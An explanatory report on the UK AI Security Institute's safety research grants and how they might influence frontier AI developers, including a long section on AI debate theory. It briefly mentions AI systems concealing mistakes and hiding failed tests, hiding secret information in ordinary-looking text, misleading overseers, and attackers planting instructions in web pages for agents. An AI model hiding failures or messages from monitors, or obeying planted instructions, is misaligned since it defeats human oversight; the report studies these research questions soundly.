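# The UK AI Security Institute's research grants and their influence on AI developers

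## The institute's grants and how money could influence AI developers

The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches the risks they pose. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The institute also gives grants to outside researchers who work on AI safety. It has run three grant programmes so far, and the largest, the Alignment Project, has awarded more than £27 million.

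The institute also wants to influence frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A grant to a university doesn't oblige these companies to do anything, so it can affect how they train models or when they release them only indirectly, through what the researchers find, where they work next, or who listens to them.

### A research body without powers

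Until 2026 the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July of that year Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute as moving to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The institute's website still carried the old department's name at the end of November. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

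The institute cannot give developers orders. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that "AISI is not a regulator". The institute depends on voluntary cooperation. The MPs pointed out that a company could therefore decline to show it a new model ahead of launch, keep quiet about an incident, or carry on as planned if the two disagreed about a model's safety. The gaps they listed in British AI law include the lack of any statutory right to examine models and the lack of any power to halt a deployment. New law would have limited reach, because American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, build most of the strongest models.

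A month earlier, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before their release. It had succeeded, and the institute's scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a body with a legal right to see the model would not have needed those weeks of diplomacy. The government has since proposed an amendment on AI-enabled cyber incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how such incidents happen, and secondary legislation and consultation with industry still have to follow.

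The AI Security Institute's aims go further than its powers. Its home page says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks, and that it works with researchers, developers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed". Its *Our Research Agenda* sets out three main ways to have an impact: keeping officials informed, turning findings into international standards and protocols, and acting as an independent technical partner to the companies, which means testing their models and telling them what to fix. Grants are not among the three but belong to a separate effort, which the institute calls "galvanising the wider research ecosystem". The agenda does not explain how that effort would affect developers.

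Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he moved to government in 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he describes two worries about the companies. The first is that safety research progresses too slowly compared with AI itself, and that every existing technique still has to reach important conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone can rely on it. The second is that market forces put even well-meaning companies under "constant pressure to prioritise speed over caution". Grants address the first worry directly by paying for more safety research. They do nothing about the market pressure unless that research changes companies' incentives.

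### The three programmes

The programmes cover different subjects, which affects what to expect from them. Alignment research works on the models themselves, to make AI systems reliably do what people intend without harmful side effects. Systemic AI safety research aims to protect the institutions and infrastructure that come to depend on AI, such as financial markets, hospitals and power grids, and may not involve changing any model.

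The institute's first programme covered systemic safety. Its second, the Challenge Fund, covered a wider range of security problems. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* lists the fund's four priorities, including control, which covers arrangements that stop an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. Most of the terms below come from the AI Security Institute's *Grants* and *The Alignment Project*.

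| Programme | Launch | Subject | Size of grant | Who could apply | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Announced May 2024 | Resilience of society and infrastructure to AI risks | Up to £200,000 | UK organisations, with overseas partners | Closed; 20 projects |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | Safeguards against misuse, control, alignment, resilience of infrastructure | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and nonprofits, UK and abroad | Was taking applications in June 2025 |
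| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Alignment and control | £50,000 to £1 million | Researchers from any field and country | Closed; over 60 projects; institute thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026 |

The Alignment Project is much larger than the other two, with an average award of roughly £450,000. Its subject is also the closest to the developers' own work.

### Five routes from a grant to a developer

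Grants could most obviously influence developers by producing results they can use. A grantee might produce a dataset, a way of monitoring a model, or a proof that a training technique fails under certain conditions. A developer might then try it on its own models and find that it works well enough to build into training or testing. The institute's in-house cyber research plans, for example, include datasets of harmful and harmless requests that can inform a company's rules on what its models refuse. Any of these steps can fail. An engineer at the company has to find time to test the result, and academics usually cannot see inside the strongest models, so a method that worked on a small model in their laboratory may not work on a large one. The Alignment Project helps by offering computing time and credits for using commercial models, but this does not put academics in the same position as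 a developer.

A grant can also train a researcher whom a developer later hires. Suppose a grant pays a young scientist for two years, she becomes good at detecting deception in language models, and Anthropic then hires her. She brings that skill and an opinion about which problems matter, and no paper may record either. Hiring her makes the company safer only if it gives her safety work. The university also loses her, which is a drawback if the grant was meant to support capable people outside the companies.

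The research agenda could also influence developers, because a government makes a subject respectable when it publishes a list of open problems and offers money for work on them. The institute says it hopes its agenda will "motivate support and funding across this research field". *The Alignment Project*, the institute's notice on the government's grants website, invites people from fields that have never considered alignment. A mathematician who would once have struggled to explain the topic to her head of department can now point to a government grant. Similarly, an employee at an AI company who wants computing time for an unfashionable safety problem could have an easier case to make if respected outsiders are working on it. This kind of influence is plausible, but slow and very hard to trace, because people rarely write down why a topic stopped sounding strange to them.

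The institute could also influence a company through the working relationship that forms when the company co-funds research. A co-funder is a company, charity or government that adds money, computing credits or other support to the institute's fund. The Alignment Project's co-funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A company that contributes has a reason to follow the research. Its staff also meet the institute's staff, and may consider a concern raised by phone that they would have ignored in a formal letter. The company could influence the institute too, since an institute that hopes for a second contribution has a reason to be tactful. Some of the contact between the institute and these companies doesn't involve grants. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic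 and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards. If Anthropic takes the institute's advice, it will therefore be difficult to tell whether the shared fund contributed to that decision.

When a grantee shows that a safeguard fails, critics, journalists or lawmakers can use this independent evidence to press the developer to act. Evidence can reach lawmakers without legal powers behind it, as the institute recently showed. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), set out their concerns about the pace of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and Burnham quoted them to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the passages he quoted included the judgement that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee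 and control them". Burnham said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI in 2027. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, so the letter may not have prompted those calls.

That letter was the institute's own work, but a grantee's finding could take the same path. The institute offered Challenge Fund applicants something close to this when it told them that their research could feed into the testing of real models and support technical advice on AI policy and international governance. The government controls both uses, and developers become involved only afterwards, if officials act on what they have learned.

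### Three tests for a lever

It is easy to tell a hopeful story about any of these routes. To call a grant a lever on a developer, three things should be true:

1. **Use:** the developer used the work.
2. **Counterfactual:** it would not have done so without the grant.
3. **Consequence:** using the work changed a decision or cost the developer something.

A developer counts as having used a piece of work if the work entered the training, testing or release of a model, or a decision about one of these. A citation or a friendly blog post is not enough. When a developer hires a researcher, the work is whatever the researcher does at the company. A developer that responds to a finding from outside has used it, even if the finding was unwelcome.

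A grant's influence depends on two counterfactuals, which are whether the research would have happened without the grant and whether the developer would have reached the same result without it. The institute required Challenge Fund applicants to offer "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is a sensible rule for a funder, but it addresses only the first counterfactual. Even if a project would never have happened without the grant, the developer could have reached the same result because its own staff were solving the problem or another university had published something just as good.

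The consequence test is needed because companies have commercial reasons to take up safety research. A model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product. Irving writes that technical safety work inside AI companies improves safety and also speeds up AI progress overall. A developer that accepts free help with something it already wanted has received a subsidy. Showing that the grant changed what the company did requires evidence of a delayed release, a feature kept switched off, computing time used to check a model instead of improving it, or a precaution the company would otherwise have skipped.

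Suppose the institute gives a university team £150,000 to build a tool that detects when an AI coding assistant conceals its own mistakes. The team publishes the tool, and a developer runs it on its next model before release. The grant passes the use test, and the institute could truthfully write in its annual report that a leading AI company uses research it funded. But if the developer's engineers had nearly finished a similar tool and would have run that one otherwise, the grant fails the counterfactual test. If the run also took only an afternoon, the results went into an appendix, and the developer released the model on the planned day with the planned settings, the grant fails the consequence test too.

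The same £150,000 would look very different if the developer had no such tool and no plans for one. The university's tool might detect the model hiding failed tests in one session out of thirty, and the company might then delay the release by three weeks to retrain it. The grant, the team and the published paper would be the same in both cases. The differences would all be inside the company, where outsiders can seldom look.

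A safety improvement that costs the developer nothing is still an improvement, and a grant that produces one may be money well spent even if it fails the consequence test. It fails because it doesn't show that the institute can get a company to do something it was disinclined to do. To pass, a grant only has to change a developer's decision. If a grantee finds a way to monitor AI agents at a tenth of the usual cost, and a developer that had decided against monitoring adopts it, the grant passes even though the developer made no great sacrifice. Lowering the cost of safety measures is probably the most realistic thing a funder without legal powers can do about the market pressure that worries Irving.

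### Shaping a field without moving a company

Field-building means increasing the number of people and organisations that work on a research subject. A grant programme can do a lot of it and still pass none of the three tests. If sixty teams took up alignment, hired students, published papers, cited one another and started a conference, the subject would have more people and probably better ideas, but no developer would have to use their work. The teams would need to persuade journal reviewers, hiring committees and other funders, who judge research by standards that may have little to do with whether an engineer at OpenAI could apply it.

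The Challenge Fund could fully meet the institute's three goals for it without any developer noticing. The institute wanted to stimulate high-quality research in its priority areas, support novel projects, and build closer ties with researchers and academia.

How much that matters depends on the subject. A systemic safety project might help a hospital notice when its diagnostic software fails, or help a bank regulator see that too many trading firms rely on the same model. The hospital or regulator can act on the findings without a developer's involvement, so it would be unfair to count the project as a failure because it didn't influence developers. Alignment research depends more on them. Academics can test a training method on small models or on models whose weights anyone can download, but only the developer can apply it to an unreleased frontier model. A larger field may eventually give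 developers better methods to choose from and better people to hire, but developers will still decide which methods to use.

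## The first two programmes: systemic safety grants and the Challenge Fund

Funders of AI safety research have to choose early on between studying AI models and studying the society that uses them. For cyberattacks, researchers who study models measure how much a model could help an attacker and look for ways to make it refuse. Researchers who study society start from a target, such as a hospital network or power grid, and look for ways to make it harder to break into. The AI Security Institute uses the same contrast to explain what it means by systemic safety, and adds that defenders could use frontier AI themselves.

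The choice largely settles who can use the results. For its first grant programme, the institute chose society.

### Why the institute began with society

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), an early notice to researchers, explained that the institute had so far concentrated on how people could misuse models and how models could cause harm by accident. The danger also depended on the systems around the models, which nobody at the institute was covering. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the grants at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. She said in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* that evaluation systems for models were now in place and that the next phase of her plan "needs to be about making AI safe across the whole of society".

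The institute also needed knowledge that AI specialists rarely have. For example, a researcher studying what goes wrong when a language model summarises patients' notes has to know how a hospital ward works. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, said the programme would gather ideas from academics, civil society and entrepreneurs, and fund groups that the institute had "little awareness of or so far underestimated".

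The political situation also favoured this choice. When applications opened in October 2024, Peter Kyle was technology secretary in the new Labour government. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, he said he wanted to speed up AI adoption, which depended on public trust. The same announcement promised "highly-targeted legislation" for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Under that plan, a law would have dealt with the developers while the grants helped everyone else prepare. The grants went ahead, but two years later MPs were still listing powers over developers that British law does not provide.

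The institute could have started by funding research on models, as it later did through the Alignment Project. Its staff could have judged those proposals themselves and told applicants which problems the developers had not solved. The best argument for starting with society is that a British funder has more influence in Britain. The government runs the health service in England and can change the rules for banks and chemical plants, while most of the strongest models come from abroad.

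That made systemic safety a reasonable way to protect Britain but a weak way to influence developers. The institute didn't present it as a way to influence them. Donelan's announcement gave the example that a suitable project could curb fake images by acting on the sites where people share them rather than on the models that produce them.

### From £8.5 million to 20 seed grants

Donelan announced up to £8.5 million of government money for the programme. Shahar Avin, a safety researcher on secondment from a Cambridge research centre, was to lead it with Christopher Summerfield, a research director at the institute. Two public funders ran the competition with them: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which mainly supports universities, and Innovate UK, which supports businesses. Applications opened on 15 October 2024 and closed on 26 November.

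The plan had two phases. In the first, the institute would spend £4 million on about 20 exploratory projects. The rest of the money would become available when it launched later phases.

More than 300 teams applied, and about one in 15 succeeded. According to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut the field to 82. A panel led by Siân John of the cybersecurity company NCC Group assessed the remaining applications before the institute made the final choice. Each winner received up to £200,000 for 12 months of work, which might pay for two university researchers after overheads. Grantees own what they produce, but the institute required them to make every reasonable effort to publish their findings and to release any software under an open-source licence, which would let AI developers use it for free.

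Twenty grants at the maximum would have used the whole £4 million budget for the first phase. The announcement does not give individual amounts, and the total would be lower if some teams asked for less. At least £4.5 million of the £8.5 million remained for later phases.

The institute appears never to have run the second phase. In May 2024 it said it would invite bids for "more substantial proposals". In its guide, it made finding good directions for these larger grants one of the main measures of the first phase's success, but said only that more information on how to apply would follow. By mid-2025 the institute was describing the systemic programme as closed to applications, with 20 projects under way and no mention of a later round. Its next two calls for proposals were for the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. It still expects to run more academic grant programmes, so it could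 yet offer larger systemic grants under another name.

The missing second phase matters because the first was designed as a search. Funding twenty small projects across a dozen fields is a good way to find out which ideas deserve a million pounds, but few of those projects will solve much in a year. If the institute had known there would be no second phase, it might have done better to put the £4 million into four or five larger projects in one sector, such as hospitals, even though it would have learned nothing about other sectors.

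### What the projects study

The table below sorts the 20 projects by who could act on them most directly, judging from their titles and the institute's short descriptions. Some could fit in more than one row.

| Who could act most directly | Subjects | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | AI agents that operate computers; locating people from photos; how AI agents compete and cooperate (two projects); running models confidentially; how AI systems make hard choices | 6 |
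| Other technology companies | AI in smart wearables; synthetic data for self-driving cars; AI agents in telecoms networks; AI agents that check information | 4 |
| Organisations that use AI | Hospitals; investment firms; courts; public-sector bodies; workplaces and unions; operators of ships and robots | 6 |
| Regulators and public authorities | Investigating AI incidents; high-hazard industries; disinformation during security incidents | 3 |
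| Unclear from the title | Resilience and accountability in "artificial intelligence navigation" | 1 |

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford are studying AI agents that operate a computer as a person would, by opening files, clicking buttons and typing commands. Their project's title includes "formulations, evaluations, and certification", which in practice would mean defining safe behaviour, testing whether agents stick to it, and trying to guarantee it for a whole class of situations, including untested ones. The guarantee is the hard part, because an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or picture, and tests can't cover every possible hiding place. A developer could run the team's tests before releasing an agent, and the maker of an operating system could limit what the agent can access.

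Bibi and Torr have since received a grant for closely related work from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*. The grant runs until June 2027 and pays for research into how malicious instructions can spread across agents that read images. The institute's second phase might have funded this sort of follow-up. It isn't clear whether the first grant helped them win the new one.

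The PRIV-LOC project studies a privacy risk from vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. These models can often guess where a photograph was taken from the road signs or plants in it, so a stalker could use one to find a person who had removed the location data from the file. Shoaib Ehsan at Southampton, Jack Stilgoe at University College London and Michael Milford at Queensland University of Technology set out to assess this risk and find ways to reduce it. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (August 2025) covers the same subject and cites earlier work by Ehsan and Milford. It may well be a product of the grant, but a shared subject doesn't prove it. Developers could respond to such research by making their models refuse to locate photographs, and social media companies could warn people before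 they post.

Michael Bronstein at Oxford leads a project on AI agents for checking information, working with Reihaneh Rabbany, Shenyang Huang and two Canadian institutions, McGill University and Mila. *Veracity* (2025) describes a tool with the same purpose, though again the link to the grant is unconfirmed. The tool combines a language model with agents that search the web for evidence, and gives the user a verdict with an explanation. Its code is open, so a newsroom could run it without a developer's permission.

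Haris Shuaib's project at Newton's Tree, a health technology company, is called "Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight". Its obvious users are hospitals. A hospital that can check a language model's work after installing it, as well as before buying it, can restrict the model to safer tasks or switch it off.

At the University of Nottingham, Carl Macrae is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. In aviation, investigators work out why an aircraft crashed and every airline hears what they found. For the same to happen in AI, someone has to report the incident, investigators need access to the evidence, and the lesson has to reach other organisations that use similar systems. A regulator could set up most of this for the organisations it oversees.

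Alexander Serb and Themis Prodromakis at Edinburgh are developing an AI-enabled guide for investment strategies, which banks and investment firms could use. The guide might also interest a financial regulator, because if many firms followed it, they could all sell at once.

### Can research outside the models influence developers?

Most of the 20 projects study things other than the model, so they give developers nothing to change. A better way to investigate accidents at chemical plants, for example, doesn't help Anthropic train Claude. But the table lists six projects about things that developers do control, so systemic research could still influence developers.

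One of the six, "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model", by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford, is about how AI systems make decisions. Chang, a philosopher, argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Suppose someone can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a teacher. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would settle the matter, but for most people it wouldn't. A system that ranks options by a single score can't represent this, because it always picks the higher score, however small the gap. A system that could recognise a hard choice might hand it to a person. Whoever builds the system would have to make that change, so this "systemic" project is about the design of AI.

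The research on photographs bears on how companies release their models. *Where on Earth?* (2025), which has no known link to the institute's grants, tests how well vision-language models can locate a picture. It uses public material that reveals where it was filmed or photographed, taking one image from each item and removing the hidden location data so that the models have only visible clues. The paper recommends teaching models when to decline a request for a precise location. Only the developer can do that for a commercial model whose weights are secret. Declining such requests would also make the model less useful, because the same skill helps a journalist check a war photograph or a robot work out where it is. A developer that accepted the recommendation would probably pass the consequence test.

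The counterfactual test is harder. *Where on Earth?* appeared in October 2025, when the PRIV-LOC grant should still have been running. If a developer now restricted its model's ability to work out where photographs were taken, it could have got the idea from that paper, from the PRIV-LOC team or from its own privacy staff.

Systemic research could also influence developers through their customers. If a hospital study found that a note-taking tool makes new kinds of mistakes whenever the developer updates the underlying model, the hospital could refuse to renew its contract unless it got notice of updates and time to test them. OpenAI could ignore one hospital more easily than the whole National Health Service. Influence of this kind would require a clear finding and a buyer willing to act on it, and nothing published about the hospital project suggests that either exists yet.

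So systemic grants can influence developers, but little about the programme made this likely. The money came from the government, so no developer had a stake in the results, and a year is a short time to produce a finding and persuade a company to act on it. In its announcements of the programme, the institute said that governments and others should be able to take up the results quickly, but it didn't set a goal of getting developers to use them.

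### The Challenge Fund returns to the models

On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after changing its name, the institute launched the Challenge Fund. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* gave the programme's budget as £5 million and linked it to the institute's "renewed security focus". With grants of £50,000 to £200,000, the fund could support between 25 and 100 projects. The £5 million is close to the sum left over from the systemic programme, but it is unclear from the announcement whether it was the same money.

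The first programme was entirely about society, which became one of four subjects in the second. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists it as "societal resilience". The other three subjects concern models or the arrangements for controlling them, and a developer could use good work on any of them. The institute also dropped the rule that a British organisation had to lead each project, which let it look for alignment researchers anywhere.

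Applicants went through two stages. They first sent a statement of eligibility and a short expression of interest, and the institute aimed to choose a shortlist within two to four weeks. Each shortlisted team then spent about two weeks developing a full proposal with a research sponsor, an institute researcher assigned to help shape it. A decision was due within four weeks. The whole process was meant to take eight to ten weeks, and according to the launch announcement, the successful projects would be named within 12 weeks, by the end of May.

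In June, the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reported that the fund had received more than a hundred applications after three months and that the institute had made several changes in response to complaints. The original terms paid grantees only when the project ended, so a small charity would have had to cover a year's salaries from its own reserves. The institute switched to monthly payments, still in arrears. It also published guidance on costs and rewrote its list of priority subjects to match its main research agenda more closely. The update invited people to apply or reapply but did not name any winners.

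The original notice appeared on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. A second notice appeared there on 3 July, with the same closing date of 1 August. Both are now marked closed, which can mean either that the department is still considering applicants or that it received no suitable offers. Both notices also give 1 April 2026 as the contract's start and end date, which looks like a placeholder.

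The institute does not appear to have published a list of Challenge Fund awards. It may still have made some without announcing them, and a grantee might mention the money only in a paper's acknowledgements. Adam Beaumont (2025), the institute's director at the time, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its funding programmes had attracted "thousands of proposals", which indicates demand for funding but not how many awards were made. Outsiders therefore have no names or project titles from which to trace a result to a developer. The systemic programme is easier to assess because the institute published who won, although its subject was further from the developers' work.

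The Challenge Fund also competed with the institute's own Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025, before the fund had closed. The Alignment Project covered two of the fund's four subjects, alignment and control, and offered up to £1 million, five times the fund's limit. Researchers in those two subjects had an obvious reason to apply there instead.

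## Writing a research agenda that outsiders will take up

The Challenge Fund gave applicants a short list of priority subjects. For the Alignment Project, the institute wrote more than a hundred research questions and published them in August 2025, soon after the project opened. It wanted mathematicians, economists and psychologists who had never worked on AI safety to find a problem among them that they already had the skills to work on.

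The agenda has two broad goals. One is to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they try to. The other is to design systems that don't try to take such actions. In its introduction to the agenda, The Alignment Project told applicants that it had deliberately focused on areas "the AI safety community currently underrates", though it would also consider projects on questions it hadn't listed.

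### Questions sorted by discipline

Safety specialists might expect an agenda to group problems by type of risk, such as deception or sabotage. The institute grouped them by academic discipline, so that a complexity theorist or a psychologist could go straight to the relevant page. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven areas, which run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Ten of them appear below, each with a sample question:

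- *Information Theory and Cryptography*: How much secret information can an AI system hide in ordinary-looking text?
- *Computational Complexity Theory*: The newest rules for debates between AI systems leave out counterarguments. Can theorists put them back without losing what the new rules gained?
- *Economic Theory and Game Theory*: If an AI system wants to mislead people, can they make it reveal more by restricting the form of its messages?
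- *Probabilistic Methods*: How can researchers estimate the chance of a failure that is too rare to find by random testing?
- *Learning Theory*: How quickly do models forget safety constraints when developers train them further?
- *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*: Do the newer debate rules work with existing language models?
- *Cognitive Science*: Does giving human raters more time to think improve training, given that they will rate fewer answers?
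- *Interpretability*: Do lie detectors that work on weaker models also work on stronger ones?
- *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*: Do AI debaters really produce dishonest arguments that nobody can check? The institute's alignment team had already asked for a dataset to test this in *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda*.
- *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*: How can developers train a reward model, which scores another model's answers, when human labels are expensive?

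The remaining area is AI control, which includes limiting what AI systems can do and using other models to watch them.

Most entries explain a problem in a paragraph, give a reason to care about it and recommend papers to read first. Many also separate questions that people have started on from those where the institute knew of no earlier work, which helps newcomers avoid repeating existing research.

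The institute also borrowed each field's vocabulary. One of its questions for economists starts from a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll. He showed that when an employer doesn't know everything an employee might do, the best contract pays the employee a fixed share of output, provided that the employee can't do anything disastrous, such as sabotage the company. A capable AI system might well have a disastrous option, so the institute asks what the best arrangement would be without that condition. An economist could make progress on this without knowing how a language model works.

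The short forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". The agenda is also uneven in detail. The institute admitted that it had given most detail on the areas its own staff and collaborators knew best, and that many of the alignment questions were about debate. It warned readers not to take this as a ranking, but newcomers will naturally prefer a problem with ten well-defined subproblems to one with only a paragraph encouraging work on it.

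### Finding the questions

The institute found many of its questions by trying to argue that an AI system was safe and noting where the argument failed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In May 2025 the alignment team said it would sketch safety cases for promising alignment methods and look for gaps. It would then restate each gap as a problem in an existing field and pay specialists in that field to solve it. The team thought ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of known problems, and that people could work on most of these problems independently.

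The first sketch was about using debate to train an honest AI system. A developer relying on it would have to defend four claims:

- Training taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave in use as they did in training.
- It is safe enough for them to be right most of the time.

Learning theorists can study whether training teaches good play, while complexity theorists can study whether good play leads to correct answers. The second question is the clearest example of the institute restating a concern about AI as a mathematical problem.

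### Debate, from a safety worry to a theorem

Scalable oversight means methods for people to judge AI work that is too hard or too long for them to check directly. In 2018, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, proposed one such method, called debate. Two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

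*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system, the critic, objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing through it step by step, and the critic replies that a software library used in one of those steps doesn't behave as described. The first system points to the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which version the company runs, rather than understand the whole program.

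The 2018 paper proved that debate could, in principle, let a judge with limited time settle a very large class of problems, including many that would take a computer far too long to solve. But the proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a dishonest argument, something real AI systems can't always do.

Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about whether a 600-digit number is prime. It is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice lies and says the number is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain it, and claims for each range that the factor isn't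 there.

Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which. He picks one to challenge, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and they continue. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of picking the false claim four rounds in a row is one in 10,000. The judge eventually looks at a tiny range, finds no factor and declares Alice the winner. Checking every range would take longer than the age of the universe. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It also appeared in OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

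A complexity theorist can state this problem without mentioning AI. The debaters become programs with limited running time, and the judge becomes an "oracle", a black box that answers simple yes-or-no questions. The theorist then asks for which problems, if any, there are rules that let an honest debater beat a dishonest one without using much more computing time than its opponent. Complexity theorists have studied similar questions since the 1980s, when they began working out how a weak computer could check the claims of a powerful one.

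Irving and two Google DeepMind researchers, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, published a partial answer in June 2025. Under their rules, Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains points if she has the direction right, and more points the further off Bob's estimate is. The debate continues on that claim, and human judgment settles the final round.

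In the prime-number debate, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will usually pick a true claim, on which Bob was wrong by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, so she gains very little from a lie that she can't locate herself.

The rules also have to let an honest Alice win, but Bob could defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on each of its many parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable, which limits what Alice can argue. In a stable argument, if each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

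For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies support it. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to hold has a ρ of 100, because a single mistake ruins it.

In a debate with *d* levels, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect to score at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. A dishonest Alice facing a good Bob averages at most that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Training that rewards the score should therefore push her towards correct answers. The main practical drawback is that the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of claims Alice makes in each round, so she can make only a few.

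The institute knew that this didn't yet amount to a convincing safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concluded that its argument was "not strong with current techniques". The agenda turned the weak points into ten problems for complexity theorists, including whether Bob's exponential computation was unavoidable and whether the paper had defined stability in the right way.

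### What the theorists did with it

Three university researchers, Lijie Chen at Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas at Austin, found that the definition was wrong and created an error in the main theorem. They fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version came out in July 2026, after Irving had left the institute for an organisation called Resolution.

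The three then extended this work with Brown-Cohen. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the probabilities with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one part to examine further.

Suppose Alice claims that 66 of the 99 papers on a subject support her, and concludes that most do. If there is really no majority, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of catching a false one by checking a single paper at random. If she claims a bare majority of 50, one false claim would overturn her conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it, so under the rules he can reject the argument as too sensitive.

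The saving grows with each level of argument. With 99 parts at each of three levels, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. Bob's method gives him at least a one-in-64 chance of tracing a lie in a single debate, and the judge can repeat the debate until a lie would almost certainly have been exposed. This holds for every question, whereas the 2025 guarantee held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no rules that treat human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better on these problems. Their definition of stability matches a quantity that complexity theorists already used, which makes the work easier for other specialists to take up.

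The institute wanted this sort of result, in which people with the right training took a well-defined problem, corrected the institute's own work and then improved on it. It is unclear whether the agenda, a grant or simply Brown-Cohen drew the three theorists in. Brown-Cohen, a Google DeepMind employee, contributed to both papers and was working on debate throughout, so the company might have reached similar results without the institute.

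### Copying developers, filling their gaps or opposing them

The institute could have paid academics to work on the problems in developers' own safety agendas. Companies would have had a clear reason to use the results. But they already have staff working on those problems, with stronger models and more computing power than academics have, so many grants would have funded work that would have been done anyway.

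The institute could instead have funded research intended to show that a company's safety methods don't work or that its model isn't ready for release. Such a result would have the best chance of passing the consequence test, because the company would have to give something up to act on it. But companies wouldn't welcome such research, and the institute depends on them for voluntary access to their models. Anthropic was also one of the fund's first backers.

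The institute mainly chose to fill gaps, picking areas that it thought others underrated. A grant in a neglected area is more likely to pay for work that wouldn't otherwise happen. But developers may have neglected the area because they looked at it and thought it unpromising, in which case nobody inside a company will be waiting for the results.

The agenda still allowed the other two approaches. The institute pointed applicants to lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control. It also asked for more efficient sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic's researchers had done much to develop this method. An academic could therefore apply with a project that closely followed a developer's priorities.

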